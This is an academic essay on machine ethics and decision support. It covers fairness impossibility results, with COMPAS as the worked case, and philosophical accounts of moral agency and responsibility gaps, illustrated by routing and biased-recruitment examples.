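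A model that learns from thousands of past plans avoids only part of the difficulty. Nobody has to list its rules, and it can handle combinations that no designer thought of, but it learns only from recorded facts, and unusual cases are rare in its data. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?*, give examples of standard models that fail in exceptional circumstances. A classic model of risk may not work for extremely unlikely events with enormous effects, and a model of a commercial supply chain may not suit humanitarian relief. They argue that analysts should know where their advice stops being valid and be able to suggest what the client should do beyond that point.

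Recognising that a case is exceptional may be harder than dealing with it. Wong and Simon describe this recognition as a technical challenge, because any machine meant to make ethical decisions would have to separate the ethically relevant information in a situation from everything else. A routing program cannot warn the planner about a hospital visit when nothing in its input refers to one.

Rules cannot foresee every case, but neither can laws and professional codes, which people still find useful. An incomplete specification can work well if someone is able to depart from it. However, not every departure is an improvement. A planner may give her friends the easy rounds and claim to be using her judgement. Bellenguez and colleagues acknowledge that giving users more room also makes them more likely to act against the designers' ethical aims. For instance, designers might include a measure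 of driver fatigue, but a planner might give priority to something else. Bellenguez and colleagues support their case for practical judgement with argument and examples, and do not measure how often planners' changes make drivers' lives better. Their case also assumes that planners keep their skill, which they may lose if they come to know the work mainly through the program.

### A design exercise on navigation apps

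Some harms are invisible to any single user, however experienced. In 2023 Bellenguez and colleagues, with Christine Solnon, set a design exercise at a summer school that the French research centre CNRS organised on the responsibility of algorithms. Participants spent several hours considering how to build a navigation tool similar to Waze or Google Maps, but with more attention to ethics. They began with an article by Cardon and Crépel on the dangers of such tools.

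Privacy was one of the main topics. Navigation apps detect traffic jams by collecting data about individual drivers. The participants considered using satellite images or combined phone signals instead, and asked what the drawbacks of collecting less personal data would be.

The participants also discussed what happens when many people follow the same advice. A side street that is an excellent short cut for one car can make its residents miserable when a thousand cars use it. The participants considered encouraging people to share cars, and barring routes through densely populated areas or past schools. They also discussed whether the tool should help reduce travel overall. People prioritized different values, which could lead to different technical choices.

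Standard methods for finding the shortest path, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, build long routes out of shorter ones. They assume that if the fastest route from A to C goes through B, then its first part is also a fastest route from A to B. This assumption can fail when travel times change during the day. Suppose that crossing a bridge takes 30 minutes for a driver who reaches it at 8:00 but only 10 minutes for one who reaches it at 8:10. The second driver leaves the bridge at 8:20, ten minutes before the first, so a slower route to the bridge can be part of the fastest route across it.

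Students can restore the property by assuming "first in, first out": a car that enters a road later also leaves it later. This is realistic for most traffic, but an ethical requirement can cause the same problem again. If designers add a penalty for driving past a school between 8:00 and 8:30, a driver who gets there at 8:25 does worse than one who gets there at 8:35. An algorithm that keeps only the fastest way to reach the school may then miss the best route. Protecting the children may therefore require a different algorithm as well as an extra rule.

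Bellenguez and colleagues report, without measurements, that the exercise made participants more aware of the political choices hidden in technical work. Universities in Grenoble and Lyon now use it in courses on algorithms. Nobody built the tool, so the exercise is better evidence of what designers can think of than of what would help residents.

Users can't always be relied on to catch the exceptions. The delivery planner hears from her drivers, but someone driving to a birthday party has no professional experience of routing and cannot see the other 999 cars that the app has sent down the same street. Only the town or the company that runs the app can notice the problem, so one of them has to keep watching after the tool is in use.

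### Some reasonable criteria contradict one another

Even a designer with unlimited foresight could not satisfy certain combinations of criteria. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous result of this kind about group decisions. Suppose each member of a group ranks three or more options, and the group wants a rule that combines these rankings into a single one. No rule can meet all four of these conditions:

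- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the members order those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.

Majority voting on each pair of options fails the first condition. Suppose a client, a resident and a driver rank three routes. The client ranks them short, quiet, scenic; the resident, quiet, scenic, short; and the driver, scenic, short, quiet. By two votes to one, short beats quiet, quiet beats scenic, and scenic beats short, so the votes produce no group ranking.

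The Borda method, which gives points for each place, avoids such circles but violates the third condition. Suppose five drivers choose between a motorway, a coast road and a town route, with two points for first place and one for second. Three drivers rank them motorway, coast, town. The other two rank them coast, town, motorway. The coast road wins with 7 points to the motorway's 6. If the council closes the town route, first place is worth one point and the motorway wins by 3 points to 2, even though no driver has changed their mind about the motorway or the coast road.

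A hospital that asks nurses, doctors and patients to rank values faces the same difficulty. It can avoid the problem by giving something up. For example, it could let the clinical director's ranking prevail, or ask people how strongly they hold their preferences, which a ranking alone does not record. Bellenguez and colleagues (2022) say analysts should be able to explain to a client what an impossibility theorem means for her problem, which partial solutions exist and what each one requires giving up.

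### The fairness calculation

Criteria for a fair risk score can conflict in a similar way, and simple arithmetic is enough to prove it. For example, a bank might use software that flags loan applicants as likely to default. Four quantities matter for any group of applicants.

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who would default.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged applicants who would default.
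- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of applicants who would repay but whom the software flags anyway.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of applicants who would default but whom the software fails to flag.

One natural demand is that a flag should mean the same thing in every group, so PPV should be equal. Another is that the software should make mistakes about people equally often whatever their group, so FPR and FNR should be equal too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls the first criterion predictive parity and the second error rate balance. She shows that four quantities are tied together by the equation

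FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR).

To see why, suppose there are *N* applicants, of whom *pN* would default. The software correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of those who would default. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* applicants who would repay gives the false positive rate.

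Now let PPV be 0.8 and FNR be 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people that differ in their base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate *p* | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag from the bank's software means an 80 percent chance of default in either group, but the software is four times as likely to mistakenly flag a reliable applicant from group A as one from group B.

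The bank could remove this difference by flagging more people in group B, until 160 of the 800 who would repay are wrongly flagged. The false positive rate would then be 20 percent in both groups, but only half of the people flagged in group B would default, and the bank would refuse more people who would have repaid. Alternatively, it could flag fewer people in group A. Keeping PPV at 0.8 while lowering the false positive rate to 5 percent would mean catching only 100 of the 500 people in that group who would default.

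This conflict came to public attention because of COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both sides' figures were correct. In these data, 51 percent of Black defendants reoffended, against 39 percent of white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity could not also have equal error rates.

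At these base rates, the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) in the equation is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPV and FNR, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider, largely because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

The equation does not show that the base rates were fair. A defendant counts as having reoffended only if the record-keepers knew about it, and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines reoffending for such tools as future arrest. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, they will arrest more of its residents for the same behaviour, and *p* will be too high there.

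Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities, such as a 30 percent chance of default. They want the scores to be calibrated, so that in each group, 30 percent of the people who receive a score of 30 percent do default. They also want people who would repay to have the same average score in both groups, and people who would default to have the same average score in both groups. These conditions can all hold only if both groups default at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

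The reason takes a few lines. Call the average score of those who would repay *x* and the average score of those who would default *y*. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different base rates, this can be true for both groups only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means that everyone who would repay gets a score of zero and everyone who would default gets a score of one. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

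This is the only claim behind "ethics is not computable" that has a mathematical proof, but Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the conflict arises whether an algorithm or a system of human decision-makers produces the scores. A loan officer who estimates risk in her head is under the same constraint, and is less likely to know it because she has never counted her mistakes. Once a bank has chosen which criterion to give up, a programmer can implement the choice fairly easily.

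The bank cannot make the choice by mathematics alone, because Chouldechova is right that fairness is a social and ethical concept. The choice depends partly on what happens to flagged applicants. If a flag adds €1,000 to the cost of a loan, reliable borrowers in group A pay on average €150 more than those in group B, because their false positive rate is 15 percentage points higher. If a flag instead brings a free meeting with a budget adviser, the same mistakes do much less harm, and the bank might reasonably care more about not missing anyone. Someone at the bank should make this decision openly and be able to defend it to applicants in group A.

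### Doing the right thing for the right reasons

Even if the bank chooses well and its software recommends exactly what a wise and fair loan officer would, Génova and colleagues would deny that the software is ethical in the way a person can be. They insist that ethics "is not an imitation game", an allusion to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

They reach this view by considering two ways of giving a machine ethics. The first is to program a code of conduct, such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. To follow that law, a robot would have to recognise who is a human being, foresee the effects of its actions and judge how good or bad they are. A child-care robot would have to weigh the pleasure of a sweet against the child's health and education by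 giving each a number, and Génova and colleagues regard such numbers as rather arbitrary.

An alternative to writing ethical rules for a machine is to have it learn from people. In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 40 million responses from the public in 233 countries and territories on whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Génova and colleagues object that a majority may be prejudiced, and that the only justification for a formula fitted to its answers is that it matches them. They also ask whether the sample should include sadists. Excluding sadists would require a moral standard that did not come from the survey.

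These are good objections to treating a survey as a moral authority, but most of them concern the machine's outputs, and better outputs could answer them. The deeper claim is that an ethical life involves wanting to be a good person, thinking critically about what others do and responding to each person as someone new. On this view, a machine that follows rules does none of these things, whether a programmer wrote the rules or the machine learned them. Génova and colleagues grant that robots may learn to do the right thing, and say it is important that they do, so their argument places no limit on how good a system's recommendations can be.

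Their proposed first commandment of ethics, that nobody should treat a person "as a vector of numbers", goes too far. A triage nurse who ignored a patient's pulse and blood pressure out of respect for his uniqueness would give him worse care. The weaker rule that nobody should treat a person only as a set of numbers seems right, and the nurse follows it by reading the measurements and also looking at the patient.

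More practically, Génova and colleagues say that human reason includes the ability to identify which problems are worth solving. Wong and Simon similarly criticise machine ethics for looking only at the moment of choice and leaving out the social background. A routing program can find the kindest route that delivers 140 parcels by five o'clock. Whether the firm should have promised this is also an ethical question, but the program will not address it if its designers have made the promise part of the input. A consultant given the same instructions could raise the question, though she might not.

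### The best case for machine ethics

Defenders of machine ethics can aim for a system that behaves acceptably in a narrow area, by whatever method works, without claiming that a program can be a good person. In *Moral Machines* (2009), which Génova and colleagues describe as a standard reference in the field, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish full moral agency from more modest levels, such as the "operational morality" of a machine with little autonomy. They also distinguish three kinds of method. Top-down methods program an ethical theory, bottom-up methods have the machine learn from examples, and hybrid methods combine the two.

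One such method, associated with the early machine ethics researchers Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, is to have a program learn principles from particular cases. This is useful because people who disagree about theories often agree about cases. Suppose experienced planners compare pairs of delivery plans that differ only in distance and in whether the driver gets a lunch break. They choose the plan with lunch when it is 12 kilometres longer, but the plan without lunch when the difference is 20 kilometres. The program can infer that these planners value a lunch break at between 12 and 20 kilometres, and more comparisons would narrow the range. Génova and colleagues describe the same technique for marking school essays, where teachers judge which of two essays is better without having to define literary quality.

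This is a good answer to the claim that conflicting theories make ethics impossible to program, since nobody had to choose a theory. It also recovers some of the planners' unspoken knowledge. The result may be wrong, because planners who have never driven a van may undervalue drivers' lunch breaks. But drivers can read and dispute "lunch is worth 16 kilometres" more easily than a habit in a planner's head. A large model with thousands of learned weights loses this advantage.

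Another method is the hard constraint, a condition that every output must satisfy. A program that treats lunch as worth 16 kilometres will cancel it to save 17, but if lunch is a hard constraint, the program can't cancel it however many kilometres that would save. Designers can add such constraints without a complete theory of ethics, just as the summer-school participants could propose barring routes past schools while disagreeing about much else. Salo-Pöntinen describes a general version called moral guards, components that check a system's outputs and let through only the acceptable ones. Someone must decide which moral code the guard applies, and the guard may have to assess outputs nobody could predict. These difficulties are serious for a system that can produce anything, but much smaller for a routing program, which produces only lists of stops and times.

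Constraints still need human oversight. If a road closes, there may be no plan that delivers every parcel, respects the legal limit on driving hours and includes lunch. The program should then report this and let the planner decide what to give up, instead of quietly dropping a condition. It may also satisfy a constraint in a useless way, for example by scheduling lunch at 9:40 a.m. The designers can add a rule about the time of day, but they may still need others. Constraints therefore make unforeseen cases less dangerous but don't help designers foresee them. They cannot overcome the fairness results, though software can show a bank what it would give up under each option before it chooses.

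Language models handle unforeseen cases better. A planner can type that a driver's wife is in hospital and ask what to do, even though no designer provided a field for this, and the model may well suggest the round that ends near the hospital. This counts against the idea that a machine can deal only with situations its designers listed in advance. But someone still has to notice that the driver is worried and think it worth mentioning.

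If people in a blind comparison preferred a model's moral advice to an expert's, that would be some evidence that the advice is useful, but it would not establish that it is right. People can agree on a prejudiced answer, as they can in the Moral Machine experiment. A stronger test would check whether the reasons given hold up when someone who knows the case challenges them, and whether the advice stays the same when only irrelevant details change.

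None of this shows that a machine acts for moral reasons, and whether any machine could be a moral agent is a separate dispute. A decision-support system may not need to act for moral reasons. The routing program only has to help produce a good plan, because the planner is there to consider the driver and decide. This holds only if she does consider him. If she sends out every plan unread, nobody at the firm that day will have thought about whether the driver should get lunch, even if the plan gives him time for it.

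## Can a system share moral responsibility with its user?

If a planner sends out a delivery plan without reading it and a driver falls asleep at the wheel after a day without a break, people may want to divide the responsibility between the planner and the routing program, since both contributed to the plan. Whether the program can be partly responsible depends on what moral responsibility requires.

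The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that philosophers have usually discussed people whose actions have clear, direct consequences. Technology complicates this by affecting which decisions people make and how. On most accounts, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she helped to cause it, could have known what might follow and was free to act otherwise. A program can easily help to cause harm, but philosophers disagree about whether it can meet the other two conditions and whether it can be a moral agent, something that can itself do right or wrong.

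### A biased recruitment program

In an invented case, an engineering company receives 1,000 job applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. A program gives each applicant a score out of 100, and a recruiter decides whom to invite for interview. She has one day, so she reads only the files with the highest scores. She invites 60 of the men (10 percent) and 16 of the women (4 percent).

The vendor trained the program on ten years of the company's hiring decisions. Managers in those years rarely hired anyone with a long career break, and most applicants with such breaks are women who have looked after children. The program therefore favours men, although nobody programmed it to do so or gave it data on which applicants were men. It also retrains itself every month on the recruiter's latest choices, which largely repeat its earlier recommendations because she chooses from the top of its list.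 One well-qualified woman with a fourteen-month break gets a score of 41, and the recruiter never opens her file.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". An agent in their sense needs three properties, and the recruitment program has all of them:

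- **Interactivity.** It responds to a stimulus by changing its state. The program takes in a CV and returns a score.
- **Autonomy.** It can change its state without a stimulus. The program retrains itself overnight at the end of the month, when nobody is using it.
- **Adaptability.** It can change the rules by which it changes its state. After the retraining, the same CV may get a different score.

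This is a modest kind of autonomy. AIhub objects that computer scientists use the word to mean that a system runs without a prompt at each step, while Kantian moral philosophers use it to mean the capacity to govern oneself by reason.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. Floridi and Sanders judge it by a threshold on things an observer can measure. For the recruitment program, an observer might measure the difference between the shares of men and women who get an interview and set the threshold at two percentage points. The difference is six points, so the program exceeds the threshold and counts as morally evil. As with the criteria for a fair risk score, people have to choose the measure and the threshold.

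Floridi developed the argument in a later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*. He calls an agent "accountable" for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and "responsible" only if it also had the relevant intentions and so deserves praise or blame. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, but the dog was playing a game. Oedipus was the source of his father's death but tried hard to avoid killing him. Floridi thinks it would be ridiculous to blame a program, but says people can still repair, disconnect or delete it, much as they would raise a river's banks after a flood.

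This is an unusual meaning of "accountable". In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Himma treats being accountable as the same thing as being morally responsible, and regards this as fairly uncontroversial. A company that calls its program "accountable" for a rejection will therefore lead most readers to think the program is morally responsible, even if the company uses the word as Floridi does.

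Whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer takes into account. Floridi's example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, filled with coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose each move. After a game, the operator removes the beads that led to a defeat or adds more of those that led to a win. An observer who watches only the games sees a player that improves its strategy, but if the observer also takes into account the boxes and the fixed rule for adding and removing beads, Menace does not adapt and is no longer an agent.

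The recruitment program is likewise an agent for the recruiter, who sees only its lists, but not for the vendor's programmers, who can read the code. So a vendor can make its program more of an agent to its customers by keeping the code secret. Floridi replies to the charge of relativism that some levels of abstraction suit a purpose better than others. But the level at which the code is visible seems better for finding out who should answer for a rejection, and the program is not an agent at that level.

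### Acting with an artefact

Johnson answered Floridi and Sanders on this point in *Computer systems* (2006). She argues that levels of abstraction that separate a machine from its designers and users are irrelevant to the debate about moral agency. For her, a technology is an artefact together with the practices, relationships and knowledge that give it a function. Considering the recruitment program without the company's hurried hiring days leaves out most of what matters.

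Johnson tests computers against five conditions that philosophers commonly set for an action:

1. There is an agent with internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, including an intention to act.
2. Something happens outwardly, such as a movement of the body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed.

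The program meets the last four conditions. Its calculations cause a list to appear on a screen, and a woman loses an interview as a result. Johnson holds that it fails the first condition, an intention to act, because such an intention arises from freedom, which computers lack.

Johnson still holds that computers are not morally neutral. Unlike a landslide that keeps an applicant from her interview, the recruitment program was made for a purpose. Johnson therefore says computers have "intentionality", a directedness that their designers gave them, and calls them moral entities but not moral agents. When the recruiter uses the program, the designer, the program and the recruiter all contribute to the action, and all three deserve moral evaluation. Johnson later developed this idea with Mario Verdicchio under the name "triadic agency". Their example was the Volkswagen emissions fraud, in which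 software reduced a car's emissions during official tests. The software was essential to the fraud, but the people behind it did the deceiving.

Johnson and Powers, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare computers with people who act on behalf of others, such as lawyers. A headhunter who works for the engineering company also pursues someone else's aims. But she has her own aims too and, unlike the program, could refuse to pass over women with career breaks.

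Johnson adds that even the most independent computers of the future will be products of human decisions. This supports her view less than it seems to, because parents and teachers also shape children, who still grow up to be moral agents. Her case depends on the claim about freedom, and a philosopher who thinks that human choices result from causes in the brain will want to know why those causes amount to freedom when the causes in a computer don't.

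### Moral agency as a joint product

Peter-Paul Verbeek, whose work informs Hernández-Ramírez's criticism of human-centred design, gives technology a larger role than Johnson does. The main example in his book *Moralizing Technology* (2011) is ultrasound scanning in pregnancy. A scan shows the foetus as separate from the mother's body and as a possible patient, whose measurements a doctor can compare with a norm. Once scans are routine, even declining one is a decision, and parents who learn that their child may have a disability must decide whether to continue the pregnancy.

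Verbeek concludes that the parents and the scanner produce the moral decision together, so moral agency also comes from the two together. He doesn't say that a scanner nobody is using is a moral agent. He defines freedom as the ability to shape one's relationship to technology's influence, for instance by understanding it and deciding how far to go along with it. He no longer defines freedom as the absence of influence, because nobody escapes the influence of technology.

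The program changes the recruiter's job. If she read the applications on paper, she would learn that one woman designed bridges before spending fourteen months at home with a baby. The ranked list shows her only the woman's score of 41. After a year, her colleagues may describe a good applicant as "an 80". Verbeek would say that the decision to reject the woman belongs to the recruiter and the program together, and that the designers should have anticipated how the list would change what the recruiter notices.

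### Where the verdicts differ

| | Source of the wrong | Is the program a moral agent? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | The program | Yes, for those who see only its lists | Only people, if anyone |
| Johnson | People acting with the program | No, although it has moral importance | The designers and the recruiter |
| Verbeek | The recruiter and the program together | Only in combination with people | People, for how they design and use it |

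None of the three models makes the program responsible, but they would differ over a slightly changed case. Suppose another recruiter uses the same program but reads all 1,000 files before looking at the scores, and invites men and women at the same rate. Floridi and Sanders would condemn the program if they measured scores and approve of it if they measured interviews. Johnson would still criticise the designers, but not what the recruiter did. For Verbeek, this recruiter and the program form a different combination, with a different moral character.

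Suppose instead that the vendor has gone bankrupt and nobody can find its staff. Floridi and Sanders's approach has an advantage here, because the company can judge the program and withdraw it without knowing what anyone intended. Johnson's approach requires knowing more of the history, but it also raises the question of why the company bought a program that predicts its managers' past preferences, which a threshold test would not raise.

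### Should only humans count as moral agents?

Fritz, Brandt and Gimpel, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, object that the models of Floridi, Johnson and Verbeek, despite their differences, all extend the concept of moral agency to cover the behaviour of computers. They propose reserving "agent" and "agency" for human beings and distinguishing the different entities, causes and relationships in human-computer interaction. They accept that computers have morally important effects but deny that calling computers agents helps anyone understand those effects.

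In an earlier German article, Fritz and Brandt (2019) argue that calling technology an agent means accepting that, in practice, nobody will be able to settle properly who is responsible when many parties are involved. In the recruitment case, the woman with the career break asks why the company turned her down. The company can answer "The system didn't select you," which is true in Floridi's sense, and use that answer to end the conversation.

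Floridi can reply that identifying the source of a harm excuses nobody. The company can find out that the program caused the rejections and repair it promptly, even if the argument about blame goes on for months. If people recognise only human agents, they may insist on finding a guilty person even where there isn't one. This is a good reason to separate the question of what caused a harm from the question of who is to blame, but a weaker reason to call the program a "moral agent", since an engineer can identify it as the source of the harm and repair it just as quickly without using that term.

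Johnson has the easiest reply, because she agrees that computers are not moral agents. She still has to defend her claim that artefacts have intentionality, but she can answer that this intentionality comes from the designers and leads back to them. Without some notion like this, the program would look like the landslide, and people would forget that somebody had decided what it should predict.

Verbeek can answer that Fritz and colleagues treat the recruiter's judgement as separate from the program, when in practice the program has already influenced what she judges and how. If only humans count as agents, designers may conclude that ethics is the recruiter's business and overlook their own influence on her. But the combination of recruiter and program cannot write to the rejected applicant, compensate her or feel ashamed. Verbeek explains better than the others how the wrong came about,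 but someone who wants an answer still has to identify the people involved.

Brey (2014), who helped develop Ethics by Design for AI, offers a way to keep both insights. He denies that artefacts are moral agents but gives them important moral roles, and he adds to the ethics of individuals a "structural ethics" of networks and arrangements. He calls artefacts moral factors, meaning things that influence whether an outcome is good or bad. On this view, the recruitment program is a powerful factor in the rejection, and everyone who put it there remains a moral agent. This vocabulary seems the most useful for decision support because it does not require settling whether computers could ever be free.

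### Eight candidates for responsibility

Keeping the word "agent" for people does not reveal which people should answer. Fritz and colleagues emphasise how complex the relationships are through which organisations provide and use machine learning. For the recruitment program, at least eight candidates come into question:

1. The researchers who invented the learning method.
2. The programmers who published it as free software.
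3. The company's former managers, whose hiring decisions became the training data.
4. The vendor's data scientists, who decided that the program should predict whom those managers would have hired.
5. The vendor's executives, who sold it without comparing its scores for men and women.
6. The consultants who installed it and switched on the monthly retraining.
7. The company's directors, who bought it and gave the recruiter one day for 1,000 files.
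8. The recruiter, who opened only the files at the top of the list.

The relationships between the people who might be responsible matter as much as who they are. The data scientists may have warned the executives about the training data, or the consultants may have told the directors that the program needed a yearly check. Each candidate can also blame another. The recruiter had no time, the directors trusted the vendor, and the vendor says its program worked well until it was retrained on the company's own choices.

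The people involved do not bear equal responsibility. The inventors of a general learning method could hardly have foreseen this use, while the data scientists chose a target that anyone familiar with hiring should have distrusted. The directors could have tested the program on old applications before using it. The recruiter is the easiest to find because her name is on the rejection letter. She may become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls.

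### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias gave the responsibility gap its name in a 2004 article. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its behaviour in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict, even in principle.
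3. So for some of what such a machine does, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Society must then either stop using these machines or accept harms for which nobody can justly be blamed. According to Matthias, there may be no culprit at all, whereas with the eight candidates the culprit is just hard to find.

Matthias's argument works best where even the kind of harm was unforeseeable, and bias in recruitment is not such a case. Perhaps the recruitment program gave career breaks little weight when the vendor delivered it and a great deal after five months of retraining. Nobody could have predicted that a fourteen-month break would lower a candidate's score by 22 points. But the vendor could have known that a program trained on old hiring decisions, and then on its own results, might disadvantage women. Similarly, someone who leaves a dog unattended in a playground cannot predict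 which child it will bite, but is still to blame if it bites one.

### Four gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are at least four responsibility gaps. Some causes are technical and others are organisational, legal or social, so even a system that never learns can produce gaps.

- **Culpability.** Nobody meets the conditions for blame or punishment. This is the gap that concerned Matthias.
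- **Moral accountability.** The people involved cannot explain their own actions to those affected. Like the loan officer, the recruiter can repeat the score but cannot explain it.
- **Public accountability.** Officials cannot explain a decision to citizens or to the bodies that supervise them. This would arise if the employer were a city council, whose members have to defend its hiring in public.
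- **Active responsibility.** People do not know, or lack the ability or motivation to meet, their obligations to prevent harm in future. None of the vendor's staff regards comparing men's and women's scores as part of their job.

The recruitment case has little or no culpability gap if the vendor was careless, but it has a serious gap in moral accountability that punishing the vendor would not close. The last gap is probably the most important for designers because it arises before anyone is harmed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for meaningful human control, under which a system responds to relevant human reasons and someone who understands it can answer for it.

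### Is the gap old?

People wondered how to distribute blame long before computers existed. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) cites a proverb that the prophet Ezekiel rejected, in which fathers eat sour grapes and their children's teeth suffer. Large organisations raise the same problem, because a harmful policy may pass through so many departments that no official seems to have chosen it. In a 2020 article, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap at all and describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology.

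The comparison with organisations is fair as far as blame goes, but the program has made it harder to get reasons for a decision. In 1990, a panel of five managers might also have rejected the woman with the career break, and no single vote would have decided it. She could still have asked each manager for his reasons, and a court could have questioned them about the judgement itself, although some would have lied and others might not have known their own motives. The recruiter has no judgement to defend because she never opened the file.

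### Can the gap be closed?

Floridi thinks it can, if people stop making intention a condition of responsibility. He is interested in distributed moral actions, good or evil results that come from steps which are neutral in themselves. Intentions do not carry over from the steps to the result:

Even if A means to cause a, B means to cause b, and a and b together cause C, it does not follow that A and B mean to cause C.

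In the recruitment case, the data scientist intends to predict managers' choices and the recruiter intends to finish by five o'clock. Together they cause the exclusion of women, which neither intended. Judged only by their intentions, neither did anything wrong. Floridi starts instead from the state of those affected. If the outcome is bad, every agent who contributed to it bears full responsibility by default, whatever they intended, though there can be exceptions.

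He adapts three ideas to make this work. Back propagation comes from neural networks, where training software measures the error in the result and passes it back through the layers, adjusting each connection that contributed. Strict liability comes from law, which sometimes makes people liable without fault. Common knowledge comes from logic and means everyone knows the rule and knows that everyone else knows it. If the vendor, the consultants and the directors all know that each will be held fully responsible for a biased result, each has a reason to check the others' work beforehand.

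This would help with active responsibility and give the applicant someone to claim against. It does not close the culpability gap, because a person held responsible without fault is not to blame. It may also extend responsibility too far. The programmers who published the learning method as free software helped cause her rejection, along with the results of thousands of other programs. If they were held fully responsible for all of those results, they would probably stop publishing.

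Some of the agents in Floridi's network are programs, so his rule, taken literally, makes the recruitment program fully responsible alongside its user. This goes beyond what he and Sanders claimed in 2004. In *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024) argue differently for a similar conclusion. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating responsibility as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour and discourage bad, which does not require free will or consciousness. On this view, people are responsible for designing, overseeing and updating a system, and the system is responsible for carrying out its task ethically.

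They give a proposal by Basti and Vitiello as an example of a system fit for such a role. The designers build ethical constraints into the training, so that a share-trading program, for example, seeks profit only from money with an acceptable origin. The program must then use a formal logic of obligation and permission to assess each decision before acting on it. Basti and Vitiello argue that a program could meet both conditions even if nobody can see how it reaches its decisions, since nobody can fully see how a human brain reaches them either.

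If responsibility is only a role, a program can have a share of it, but that share changes very little. Holding a person responsible works partly because she minds what others think of her and can resolve to do better. When a program performs badly in its role, people have to notice, retrain it and compensate the victims. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues accept this, writing that delegation does not absolve humans, who keep the ultimate responsibility for the whole arrangement. So even on the theory most favourable to sharing, the program's role does not reduce the responsibility of the recruiter and the directors.

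### Are some gaps acceptable?

John Danaher argued in 2022 that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when they face tragic choices, where strong moral claims conflict and every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients may be troubled by her decision for the rest of her life. People already pass such choices to committees or other people, who then suffer instead. Passing them to a machine would spare everyone that suffering, but only if nobody insists on blaming someone for what the machine chooses.

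This humane argument may apply to some cases of triage, but it hardly applies to recruitment. Rejecting a qualified woman because she looked after a baby involves no tragic conflict, and the company could have avoided it with a simple test. Perhaps the company could leave a real tie between two equally good applicants to chance, but the directors would still have to justify their decision to use a lottery. It may be acceptable for no one to be responsible for the choice between two applicants, but someone should be responsible for the decision to let a machine choose.

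### What designers would do differently

A designer who follows Floridi and Sanders would have the program compare interview rates every week and stop producing lists when the difference exceeded the two-point threshold, without waiting for an inquiry into anyone's motives. Floridi's later work suggests adding a contract under which the vendor, the consultants and the company each owe a wrongly rejected applicant full compensation and settle the shares among themselves afterwards.

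Johnson's account gives the designer a reason to record why the program has its target, who chose it and how the vendor assumed the program would be used. If the vendor assumed that a recruiter would read 300 files and the company gives her time for 100, the record shows that the company departed from the vendor's assumption. Verbeek would have the designer watch the recruiter at work to see what she stops noticing once she has a ranked list. The designer might then show her the applicants' work before their scores.

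Under Fritz and colleagues' distinction, the rejection letter would say "we did not select you" and name a person who can explain the decision, and the screen would not say that "the AI recommends" anyone. These changes take almost no effort, but naming someone is useless if that person can't find out more than the recruiter can.

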